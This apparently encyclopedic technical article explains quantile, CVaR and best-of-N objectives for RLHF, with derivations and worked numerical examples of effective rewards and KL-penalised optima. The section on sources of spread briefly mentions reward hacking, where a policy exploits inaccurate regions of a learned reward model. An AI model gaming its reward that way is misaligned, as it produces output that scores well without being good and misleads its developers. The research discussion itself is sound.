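# Quantile and inverse-CDF objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback

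## The reward distribution and its quantile function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, and more recently image generators, on people's judgements of their output. It is usually used to raise the average score of a model's responses. A smaller body of work instead aims to raise the score of a typical response, the worst tenth of responses, or the best of several attempts. The quantile function, or inverse cumulative distribution function (inverse CDF), describes all of these in one notation.

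### The training pipeline and its objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions. Next, the model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator marks the better one. From many such choices, a separate network, the reward model, learns to assign a single number r(x, y) to any prompt x and response y. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that the responses it samples score higher. The whole response counts as one action and receives one reward.

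Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 1 between the scores means the judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the predictions.

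The optimisation step starts from a model that already works well, and the reward model is only an approximation, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. For one prompt the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

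This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. With both terms under one average, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from the distribution

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so this distribution is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model answers a prompt well (reward 1.0) 40% of the time and badly (reward 0.2) the rest of the time. With β = 0.5 the reweighting multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(0.8/0.5), about 5, and the share of good answers rises from 40% to 77%. With β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%.

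### From the CDF to weighted quantiles

For a fixed prompt and policy, the reward distribution is the distribution of scores across responses sampled from the policy. Its CDF, F(r), is the probability that a sampled response has reward at most r. The quantile function maps probabilities back to rewards, with Q(u) defined as the smallest reward r for which F(r) is at least u. Q(0.5) is the median, and Q(0.9), the 90% quantile, is the lowest score such that at least 90% of responses score at or below it.

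The mean is the area under the quantile function. To see why, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and look up Q(u). The result is at most r exactly when u is at most F(r), and this happens with probability F(r). So Q(u) has the same distribution as the reward of a sampled response, and the same average:

E[r] = ∫₀¹ Q(u) du.

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, use this device in a study of image generators and put a weight function φ(u) under the integral, which gives the quantile-weighted objective

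∫₀¹ Q(u) φ(u) du.

Setting the weight φ(u) to 1 for every u gives the mean reward. Putting more weight near u = 1 emphasises a policy's best responses, and putting more near u = 0 emphasises its worst. A single quantile, such as the median, is the limiting case in which all the weight is at one value of u.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), used in both finance and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, is the average reward within the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its weight function equals 1/α for u up to α and zero above. Many texts apply CVaR to costs, where the worst outcomes are in the upper tail rather than the lower. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, place it in a wider class called spectral risk measures. The weight function of a spectral risk measure is non-negative, integrates to one and never increases with u, so a better outcome never gets more weight than a worse one.

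*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives a shorter formula for CVaR: the average of all rewards at or below the α-quantile. The two definitions agree when rewards vary continuously but can differ when many responses share a score. For the reference model above with α = 0.8, the worst 80% of responses consist of the 60% that score 0.2 and a further 20% that score 1.0, so CVaR is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0)/0.8 = 0.4. But the 80% quantile is 1.0, so the shorter formula averages every response and gives the overall mean, 0.52. The integral is the safer definition for right-or-wrong rewards because they take only two values, and many responses therefore tie.

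Including the KL penalty in the reward makes no difference when the objective is the mean, but it matters when the objective is a tail average. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR, prompt by prompt, to the penalised reward r − β log(π/π_ref). At the optimal policy of ordinary RLHF, this penalised reward equals β log Z(x) for every response, so its CVaR equals its mean. No policy has a higher penalised mean, and a lower-tail average can never exceed the mean. The ordinary RLHF solution therefore also maximises the CVaR objective at every α, provided the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Differences between risk levels must then come from the limits of the network or its training. If the penalty is outside the tail average, as in CVaR(r) − β · KL, this argument no longer holds and the optimum generally depends on α.

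Best-of-N selection emphasises the upper end of the distribution. A system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Lambert notes that the premium tiers of chat products often use related techniques, spending extra computation on each query. The expected reward of the selected response is again a weighted average of quantiles, and the weight shifts towards u = 1 as N grows.

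### Two policies whose ranking reverses

Suppose policy A always scores 0.6 on some prompt, while policy B has the same reward distribution as the reference model above, scoring 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. A's quantile function is constant at 0.6. B's is 0.2 for u up to 0.6 and 1.0 beyond that, so the area under it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52.

| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
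|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Median, Q(0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% quantile, Q(0.9) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected best of four | 0.6 | about 0.90 |

With four draws from B, the chance that all fail is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The best reward is 0.2 in that case and 1.0 otherwise, so the best-of-four average is 0.896.

A does better on the mean, the median and the worst tenth, while B does better on the 90% quantile and the best of four. B is already ahead with the best of two draws (0.71 against 0.6). Whether a quantile objective favours risk-taking depends on which quantiles it weights, since the median, like the mean, favours A here. A developer who shows users one unchecked answer has reason to choose A, while one who can generate four answers and has a scorer good enough to pick the best has reason to choose B.

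### Three sources of spread

The variation discussed so far comes from sampling several responses to one prompt. Rewards also vary because some prompts are harder than others, and because raters and reward models are uncertain about the quality of a given response. Papers on quantile objectives differ in which of these sources of variation they consider.

Wang and Ying measure variation among responses to the same prompt. They compute a quantile function for each prompt, using 128 images per prompt in their diagnostic experiments, and then average over prompts. Pooling the rewards of all prompts before taking the quantile gives a different number. For example, a policy might score 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability on an easy prompt, and 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a hard one. The two medians are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The median of the pooled rewards is 0.3, the smallest score with at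 least half the pool at or below it. The gap is wider for the worst third of rewards. Computed separately, the worst thirds are 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The worst third of the pool is 0.1 and 0.2, both from the hard prompt, which average 0.15. The mean is 0.5 either way, so the choice doesn't matter in ordinary RLHF, which optimizes the mean.

An objective on the pooled lower tail thus trains mostly on hard prompts, whereas a per-prompt objective trains on the weakest responses to every prompt, including the easy ones. The same choice arises at the upper tail. In Lambert's example, a developer has four responses to each of five prompts and wants to keep five responses for further fine-tuning. Selecting the best response to each prompt keeps one per prompt, while selecting the five highest-scoring responses overall keeps two from one prompt and none from another.

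Several methods pool rewards across prompts. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, generate a completion for each prompt in a batch and update the model on the completions with the lowest returns. A completion for a difficult prompt can therefore fall in the tail even when it is about as good as the model could produce. Liu and colleagues write this objective separately for each prompt, which does not match the published algorithm.

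*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pools rewards for a different reason. Its rewards are verifiable, meaning that a rule-based checker returns one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. The reward for a single question therefore has only two possible values, and if every sampled answer is wrong, methods that compare answers to the same question receive no training signal. *RiskPO* instead adds up the scores of several questions in a bundle and takes quantiles of the total, which reflect both luck in sampling and the difficulty of the questions. *CurveRL* (2026) ranks the prompts themselves, using quantiles of their pass rates (the share of correct answers for each prompt).

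Learned rewards are also difficult to compare across prompts. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the model would fit the comparisons equally well if every response to the hard prompt above scored one point more. The worst third of the pool would then be 0.7 and 0.8, both from the easy prompt, although the order of responses within each prompt would not change. Using one network to score all the prompts presumably limits such offsets to some degree, but the training loss does not determine them. Verifiable rewards don't have this problem, because zero and one mean the same on every question.

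F describes how scores vary across responses and does not capture uncertainty about the score of a single response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the scores of two responses differ by one point, 27% of judgements favour the lower-scoring one. The reward model reduces such disagreement to a single score per response, so F does not record it. That score may also be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy with inaccurate regions that a policy can exploit, and more so as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. Responses with mistakenly high scores fall in the upper tail of F along with those that deserve high scores, and no quantile of F distinguishes between them. It is possible to take a quantile over raters or reward models, but this requires several scores for the same response, which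 the standard pipeline does not produce.

### A fixed CDF and the policy's own quantiles

Papers on this topic use "CDF" and "quantile" for two different operations. The first applies a fixed CDF to each reward, for example the CDF of the reference model's rewards on the same prompt, and maximises the average result, E[F_ref(r(x, y))]. The second maximises ∫₀¹ Q(u) φ(u) du, where φ is a weight function and Q is the quantile function of the current policy's rewards, which changes during training.

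Either operation can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose that, for some other reference model, 30% of responses score at most 0.2, half score at most 0.6 and all score at most 1.0. After the transformation, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. B now ranks higher because the new scale stretches the step from 0.6 to 1.0 and shrinks the step from 0.2 to 0.6. The objective is still an average of fixed scores, so the exact solution from earlier applies with F_ref(r) in place of r. The CDF must stay fixed because if each policy's rewards passed through that policy's own CDF, the average would be one half for any continuous distribution, and there would be nothing to maximise.

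A policy that acts as A or B with equal probability for each response has a value of 0.54 under the fixed CDF, exactly halfway between the values of A and B. Its expected best of four is 0.83, above the halfway point of 0.75. Under the policy's own quantiles, then, the value of a response depends on what else the policy produces, so no fixed table of scores can represent the objective across all policies. A gradient method has to recompute each response's value as the policy changes.

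## Why a quantile or tail objective selects a different policy from the mean

At any single policy, a quantile-weighted objective gives each response a score, which is the value of adding a little probability to that response. These scores, called effective rewards, show where the mean, a quantile, a lower-tail average and the best of several attempts begin to favour different responses.

### Deriving the effective reward

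Suppose the rewards for a prompt lie between a and b, and the weight function φ is non-negative and integrates to one. The quantile Q(u) equals a plus the length of the stretch from a up to Q(u), and a point t lies in that stretch exactly when F(t) < u. Substituting this into ∫Q(u)φ(u)du and changing the order of integration gives

J(π) = a + ∫ₐᵇ [1 − Φ(F(t))] dt,

where Φ(u) is the total weight that φ places on quantiles below u. With φ = 1 this is the familiar rule that the mean equals a plus the area above the CDF.

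Take a small probability ε away from a response with reward s and give it to one with a higher reward r. F(t) falls by ε for every t between s and r and stays the same elsewhere. Φ(F(t)) therefore falls by about ε·φ(F(t)) on that stretch, and the objective rises by ε times the integral of φ(F(t)) from s to r. That integral is w(r) − w(s), where

w(r) = ∫ₐʳ φ(F(t)) dt

is the effective reward. To first order, a policy trained on J changes exactly as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning with w in place of r.

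The same result follows from a policy-gradient theorem for a broad class of risk measures in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025). In the notation used here, the theorem gives ∇J = −∫ φ(F(t)) ∇F(t) dt, where ∇F(t) = E[1{r ≤ t} ∇log π(y|x)]. Substituting the second expression into the first gives ∇J = E[w(r) ∇log π(y|x)]. Because ∇log π(y|x) has mean zero, adding a constant to w does not change the gradient.

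Since φ is never negative, w never decreases, so no objective of this kind scores a worse response above a better one. These objectives differ in how much value they give to each increase in reward.

### Four cases

For the mean, φ = 1 and w(r) is r itself, up to a constant.

For a single quantile at level τ, all the weight is at u = τ. The effective reward is then zero below q = Q(τ) and 1/f(q) above it, where f is the density of rewards, so only the side of q on which a response falls matters. The density appears because a small shift of probability moves the quantile a long way when few responses score near it. Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization*, give the matching gradient, −∇F(q)/f(q), and point out that the density is hard to estimate from samples. Weight functions that do not concentrate weight at a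 single level do not need the density.

CVaR puts weight 1/α on quantile levels up to α and zero on those beyond, so its effective reward is w(r) = min(r, q)/α with q = Q(α), again up to a constant. This increases with r up to q and is flat above it. The standard CVaR gradient, which *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen et al., 2025) takes as its starting point, multiplies ∇log π by (r − q)/α for responses with reward at or below q and by zero for the rest. This is the same effective reward with the constant q/α subtracted.

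When rewards are binary, capping them can eliminate the gradient. If a model fails a question 70% of the time, the worst half of its responses all score zero, so q = 0 and every response has the same effective reward. The gradient stays at zero until the failure rate drops below one half. Mead and colleagues describe this flat-tail problem and note that it is most likely early in training, when a policy most needs to learn from its successes.

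For the best of k draws, the highest reward is at most r with probability F(r)ᵏ. The weight is therefore φ(u) = k·uᵏ⁻¹, and

w(r) = k ∫ₐʳ F(t)ᵏ⁻¹ dt.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives this expression without assuming a continuous reward distribution, so it also covers tied rewards. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim et al., 2026) interprets the gradient as weighting each response by k times the expected value of the group, given that this response is one of its k members. Up to a constant, this weight measures how much the response adds to the value of the other k − 1 draws.

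### An example with three rewards

Suppose a policy earns rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The CDF of its reward is 0.2 from 0 up to 0.5, and 0.8 from 0.5 up to 1.

| Objective | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best of four | 0 | 0.016 | 1.04 |
| Average of the worst half | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the best of four, the step from 0 to 0.5 is worth 4 × 0.2³ × 0.5 = 0.016, and the step from 0.5 to 1 is worth 4 × 0.8³ × 0.5 = 1.024. The second step is worth 64 times as much, although both raise the raw reward by 0.5. The first step helps only if the other three draws all score 0, which happens 0.8% of the time, while the second helps whenever none of the other three scores 1, which happens 51% of the time.

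The average of the worst half reverses this. Its threshold is 0.5, so replacing failures with mediocre answers raises the objective by 1 per unit of probability moved, while replacing mediocre answers with excellent ones doesn't raise it at all. The median is also 0.5, and small changes don't move it, so its effective reward is the same for every response. The median changes only once more than half the responses score 1 or at least half score 0.

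An effective reward is a slope of the objective, so averaging it does not give the objective's value. For example, the worst half of the policy's outcomes has an average reward of 0.3, but the policy's average effective reward in the third row is 0.8.

Sometimes even the slope depends on the direction of the change. The worst fifth of this policy's outcomes are exactly those with reward 0, and the next-lowest reward is 0.5. Moving probability ε from reward 0 to reward 1 raises the average of the worst fifth by 2.5ε, but moving it from 1 to 0 leaves that average at zero. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) proves that CVaR in general has no variational derivative, the counterpart of w for continuous outputs, and uses a smoothed version instead.

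### The optimum under a KL penalty is a fixed point

Ordinary RLHF has an explicit solution, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Replacing the mean by J and keeping the penalty gives a condition of the same form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w*(r(x, y))/β).

The effective reward w* is computed from the CDF of π*, so π* appears on both sides of the equation. Matrenok and colleagues prove that if the objective is differentiable, any optimum satisfies this equation. They also prove that if the objective is also concave in the policy, a policy that satisfies the equation is the unique optimum.

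Plugging in the current CDF can badly overshoot the fixed point. For example, when the reference is the three-reward policy, β = 0.25 and the objective is the best of four, reweighting by the effective rewards in the table puts 94% of the probability on excellent answers, which have reward 1. Four draws from that policy almost always include an excellent answer, so the effective reward of an excellent answer falls from 1.04 to less than 0.001. Reweighting the reference by the new effective rewards then gives almost exactly the reference again. The fixed point lies between these two policies, with 46% on reward 1.

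Matrenok and colleagues find the optimum by first guessing the probability of the lowest reward. That guess determines F on the first step, which determines the effective reward of the next level, and so on upwards. They then adjust the guess until the probabilities sum to one. With the same β, the other objectives have the following optima.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
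| Reference | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Optimum for the mean | 1.3% | 28.5% | 70.2% |
| Optimum for the best of four | 13.2% | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Optimum for the worst half | 0.03% | 5.2% | 94.8% |

The policy that is optimal for best-of-four fails ten times as often as the policy that is optimal for the mean. Four draws from it already include an excellent answer 92% of the time, and improving on that isn't worth the extra divergence from the reference policy.

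The objective in the last row produces the largest share of excellent answers, even though it is cautious. The threshold has risen to 1, so the cap no longer binds and the effective reward is r/α, or 2r. This is the same as ordinary RLHF with β halved. Comparing objectives at one value of β therefore mixes two effects, the shape of the weighting and how strongly the objective pushes the policy away from the reference.

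### Why upper-tail weights are easier to optimise

Besides the optimum for the worst half in the table, another fixed point is the policy with probabilities of 0.5%, 74.7% and 24.9%. Its median reward is 0.5, so the effective rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and reweighting the reference by them reproduces the policy. Both policies are local maxima, but this one scores 0.445 on the penalised objective, against 0.611 for the one in the table. Training that starts at the reference and takes small steps settles at the lower-scoring policy, because rewards of 0.5 and 1 have the same effective value during that training.

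This cannot happen with the best of four, because its J is concave in the policy. For any fixed t, F(t) is linear in the policy, so a policy that picks between two others by a coin flip has the average of their CDFs. If φ never decreases with u, then Φ is convex, which makes 1 − Φ(F(t)) and its integral J concave in the policy. The KL penalty is strictly convex, so subtracting it from J leaves a single maximum. The same holds for the best of k and the average of the top fraction of responses, because φ never decreases in either case.

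For a spectral risk measure such as lower-tail CVaR, φ never increases, and the same reasoning makes J convex. The penalised objective is then one convex function minus another, so it may have several peaks. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) includes the equivalent result for losses, which is that expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) is concave in the probability distribution, while a single quantile is neither convex nor concave. Switching from losses to rewards flips the sign, so concave becomes convex.

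Policy A from the earlier example always scores 0.6, and policy B scores 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. The worst half of A's scores averages 0.6, and the worst half of B's averages 0.2. For an equal mixture of the two policies, the worst half averages 0.36, which is below the midpoint of 0.4. The mixture's expected best of four, by contrast, was above the midpoint for that measure. The variety added by mixing therefore helps a user who keeps the best of several draws but hurts one who must accept the worst.

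The objective's concavity here is in the response probabilities. Those probabilities depend nonlinearly on the neural network's parameters, so even a concave objective doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on the parameters will find the optimum.

### Fixing the threshold in CVaR

CVaR has a structure that makes its several peaks manageable. It can be written as a maximum over a threshold t:

CVaR = max over t of { t − E[max(t − r, 0)]/α }.

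The slope of the bracket in t is 1 − P(r < t)/α, so the best t is the α-quantile. Once t is fixed, the rest of the bracket is an average of a fixed score, min(r, t)/α plus a constant. The penalised problem becomes ordinary RLHF with a capped reward, and its solution is the reference model reweighted by exp(min(r, t)/(αβ)). What remains is a search over the single number t for the highest value of

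G(t) = t + β log E_ref[exp(−max(t − r, 0)/(αβ))].

The average is taken over the reference model's responses, so a developer can score one batch of them in advance and reuse the scores for every t. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition in a two-stage method for image and molecule generators. The method first finds the threshold, then runs one ordinary fine-tuning job with the capped reward. The paper compares it with Flow Density Control, an earlier method that recomputes the effective reward after each of K fine-tuning runs. For the upper-tail version, it shows that the policy found in one run is a fixed point of those repeated updates.

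For the lower tail, G can have more than one peak, although they also claim that it is strictly concave. In the three-reward example, G is 0.445 at t = 0.5, falls to 0.409 near t = 0.64 and rises to 0.611 at t = 1. Their theorem assumes continuous rewards, but the dip remains when each of the three rewards is spread over a narrow interval. The second derivative of G has a positive term from the variance of the event r < t and a negative term from the density of rewards at t. The published proof omits the density term and gives the variance term a minus sign. For the upper tail, both terms are positive, so G is convex and the corresponding search, which minimises over t, has no local minima that aren't global.

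Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, analyse the same search for costs instead of rewards and correctly conclude that the function to be minimised is not convex in general, so it may have several local minima. They prove that it is convex exactly when the density at every threshold is large enough relative to the reweighted probability on either side. Rewards that cluster with gaps between them violate this condition. A log-concave reference distribution with a bounded convex cost is sufficient for convexity, but this result assumes outputs in a continuous space and so has little bearing on text. Their general remedy is to add a quadratic penalty on the threshold, strong enough to remove the extra minima, which introduces some bias towards a chosen centre. Since the threshold is the only unknown and the scores are stored,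 trying a grid of thresholds would also find both peaks. Gradient training that follows the current policy's quantile does not compare thresholds across the whole range in this way.

Mead and colleagues prove a related result without a KL penalty. If the cap C equals the α-quantile of a CVaR-optimal policy, then any policy that maximises the average of min(r, C) is CVaR-optimal. The proof allows the policy to be restricted, but it requires the right cap. In the three-reward example, the right cap is 1. With a cap of 0.5, a policy that always scores 0.5 has the same capped average as one that always scores 1. The right cap is unknown in practice, so Mead and colleagues update C during training and keep it above a floor set slightly higher than the score of a policy that does nothing.

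### When the objectives agree and what separates them

Suppose each response has a fixed reward, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and there is no KL penalty. Putting all the probability on the best response makes every quantile equal to the highest reward, so this policy maximises the mean, every quantile, CVaR and the best of k at once. Other policies can also maximise some of these objectives. For example, any policy that gives the best response more than 10% probability maximises the 90% quantile. But neither a cautious nor a risk-seeking objective requires a different policy from the mean, because the best response is also the safest.

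This agreement no longer holds when a KL penalty is kept outside the tail average, because the penalty discourages concentrating probability on the best response, as the table of optima showed.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of question apart, and answer X is right for 60% of the questions and answer Y for the rest. Always giving X produces the highest mean score, 0.6, but four attempts are then no better than one because they are all the same. Giving X 53% of the time and Y otherwise lowers the mean to 0.51 but raises the average best of four to 0.94. Matrenok and colleagues describe this effect of best-of-k objectives as "hedging the bets".

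When rewards are noisy, the objectives can favour different policies even if the policy is unrestricted and unpenalised. Suppose A and B are two responses instead of two policies, so that A always receives 0.6 and B receives 1.0 or 0.2 depending on the rater. Neither response is best at every quantile. The mean and the median favour always giving A. The best-of-four objective favours giving B about 92% of the time and A the rest, provided each attempt gets a fresh rating. A response's effective reward is then the average of w over the ratings it might receive.

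Pooling rewards across prompts makes the objectives select different policies only when something else limits the policy, because giving the best response to every prompt maximises every quantile of the pool as well as the mean. In the earlier example, the rewards are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on an easy prompt and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a hard one, and the threshold for the worst 40% of the pool is 0.3. The effective rewards on the hard prompt are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while every response to the easy prompt gets 0.75, so the easy prompt provides no training signal. Methods that take their quantile over a whole batch, such as that of Chaudhary and colleagues, behave the same way.

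Training with small groups of samples optimises a smoothed version of the tail average. The average of a small group is an unbiased estimate of the mean, but the lowest of four rewards is a biased estimate of the average of the worst quarter. For the three-reward policy, the expected lowest of four is 0.21, while the worst quarter averages 0.10. Parmas and colleagues show that any fixed weighting of k sorted rewards corresponds to a smooth weight function over quantiles, which approaches a sharp cutoff such as CVaR's only as k grows. In a one-dimensional test with a known answer, they found that larger groups brought the gradient closer to the 20% CVaR gradient but made it noisier.

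### What happens when the rewards are rescaled

Applying an increasing function g to every reward changes each quantile from Q(u) to g(Q(u)), so the policy with the higher median still has the higher median afterwards. The same holds for any other single quantile. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, 2016) therefore treats the quantile as an ordinal criterion, which needs only an order over outcomes. This is attractive when the numbers are hard to interpret, as reward-model scores often are.

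Averages lack this property because they depend on the distances between rewards. Cubing the rewards of policies A and B turns 0.6 into 0.216 and 0.2 into 0.008, and leaves 1.0 unchanged. A's mean was higher than B's before cubing (0.6 against 0.52) but is lower afterward (0.22 against 0.40). The average of the worst 80% also reverses, from 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B to 0.22 and 0.26. The average of the worst tenth favors A under any increasing function, because those rewards are all 0.6 for A and all 0.2 for B. The ranking by expected best of four can also reverse, under a function that flattens the top of the scale. If 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 become 0, 0.95 and 1, B's expected best of four is 0.87, below A's 0.95.

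Linear changes to the rewards have milder effects. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the optimum of any per-prompt objective, as Matrenok and colleagues note for the mean and the best of k. Multiplying them by a positive constant preserves all the rankings above, but it changes the penalised optimum just as dividing β by that constant would.

Once the penalty is added, rescaling the rewards can also change which policy is best under a quantile objective, even if their order stays the same. With the three-reward policy as the reference and β = 0.25, raising the median from 0.5 to 1 requires putting slightly more than half the probability on reward 1. The smallest penalty for doing this is 0.056, so the gain of 0.5 makes the change worthwhile. If the middle reward were 0.95 instead of 0.5, the responses would have the same order, but the gain would be only 0.05,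 which is less than the penalty, and the best policy would be the reference itself.

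## Best-of-N selection as a weighting of reward quantiles

The expected reward of best-of-N selection is a weighted average of the reward quantiles of the model that generates the candidates. Below, that model is the reference model, whose rewards have CDF F and quantile function Q.

### The largest of N uniform draws

To sample N rewards, draw u₁ to u_N independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and look up Q for each. Q never decreases, so the largest u gives the highest reward. The largest of the N draws is at most u only when all of them are, and this has probability uᴺ. Its density is therefore N·uᴺ⁻¹, which gives

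E[best of N] = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du.

The formula also holds when the reward distribution is not continuous. For policy B from the earlier example, which has only two possible rewards, it again gives 0.896 when N = 4.

| N | Half the weight lies above | 95% of the weight lies above | Weight above u = 0.9 | Weight above u = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 0.500 | u = 0.050 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | u = 0.841 | u = 0.473 | 34% | 4% |
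| 16 | u = 0.958 | u = 0.829 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | u = 0.989 | u = 0.954 | 99.9% | 47% |

At N = 64, half of the weight is on the top 1.1% of responses. For large N, about 63% of the weight is on the top 1/N of responses, and the rest is on lower-reward responses, decreasing as reward falls. Best-of-N is therefore a smoothed version of the average of the top 1/N, which puts all its weight on that top fraction.

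### The distribution of the selected response

For best-of-N to return a response y, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must score lower. This gives the selected response the density

π_N(y|x) = N · F(r(x, y))ᴺ⁻¹ · π_ref(y|x).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) states this formula for a continuous distribution of responses with no tied rewards. Selection multiplies the density of the best response by N and that of the worst by zero. The multiplier depends only on rank, so applying an increasing function to the rewards changes the expected reward but not which response is selected.

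The selected response has a win rate of N/(N + 1) against a fresh draw from the reference model. The N candidates and the fresh draw all come from the same distribution, so by symmetry the fresh draw has the highest reward with probability 1/(N + 1).

For the KL divergence, let M be the largest of the N uniform draws. The divergence is the average of log(N·Mᴺ⁻¹), or log N + (N − 1)·E[log M]. Each −log uᵢ is an exponential variable with mean 1, and the smallest of N such variables has mean 1/N, so E[log M] = −1/N. The result is

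KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 4, 16 and 64, the win rates are 80%, 94.1% and 98.5%, and the divergences are 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats. These figures are the same for every prompt and every continuous reward distribution.

### Discrete and tied rewards

Responses are discrete, and many can share a reward. Suppose a response sampled from the reference model has a given reward with probability p and a lower reward with probability P. Best-of-N then returns a response with that reward with probability (P + p)ᴺ − Pᴺ. If ties are broken at random, responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives the same expression for a single response, with p as that response's probability, but this is exact only if no other response has the same reward.

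Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL formula becomes an upper bound in the discrete case. The win rate then depends on how ties count. Gui and colleagues show that N/(N + 1) lies between the win rate that counts only strict wins and the one that also counts ties as wins. These two rates differ by at most N times the probability that two reference draws tie. The continuous formulas are therefore accurate for long, varied answers with finely graded scores, but inaccurate for right-or-wrong rewards.

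If a model answers correctly 40% of the time, best-of-four raises this to 87%. The selected answer strictly beats a fresh one 52% of the time and at least ties 95% of the time, while the formula for continuous rewards gives a win rate of 80%. The KL divergence is 0.48, compared with 0.64 from the continuous formula. As N grows, the actual divergence approaches log(1/0.4), or 0.92, while the continuous formula grows without limit.

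### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

A response with reward r beats a response sampled from the reference model with probability F(r), so a policy's win rate is the average of F(r) over its responses. Maximising the win rate under a KL penalty is therefore ordinary RLHF with F(r) as the reward. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(c·F(r)), where c = 1/β. Gui and colleagues derive this policy and give formulas for its win rate and KL divergence. The last column below follows from those formulas.

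| N | KL divergence | Best-of-N win rate | Highest win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The gap is largest at N = 2, where it is just under one percentage point. It shrinks as N grows because nearly all the weight moves close to u = 1, where the two weightings, uᴺ⁻¹ and exp(−(N − 1)(1 − u)), have almost the same shape.

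The theorem assumes continuous rewards without ties, and it defines a win by the same reward used for selection. If people disagree with the reward model about which response is better, the result does not establish how often they would prefer the selected one. Win rate also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, and Gui and colleagues accept that it is the wrong goal when rewards have a meaningful absolute scale.

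KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. In one paper's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, estimated KL did not reflect large differences in response length between training methods. Best-of-N also requires N generations per answer, so the paper trains a model to imitate it with a single generation.

### Comparison with the optimum for mean reward

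The policy with the highest mean reward at a given KL divergence reweights the reference by exp(r/β), so, unlike in best-of-N, the size of each reward matters as well as its rank. Best-of-four has a KL divergence of 0.47 from the three-reward policy described earlier, and exponential reweighting gives the same divergence when β is about 0.30.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 | Mean reward |
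|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 0.2% | 40.8% | 59.0% | 0.794 |
| Reweighted by exp(r/β) | 2.2% | 35.4% | 62.4% | 0.801 |

Best-of-four nearly eliminates failures, because it returns one only when all four draws fail. The other policy fails more often but gives more excellent answers, and its mean reward is slightly higher. Both differ from the previous section's optimal policy for best-of-four, which fails 13.2% of the time because its user then draws four responses from it and keeps the best.

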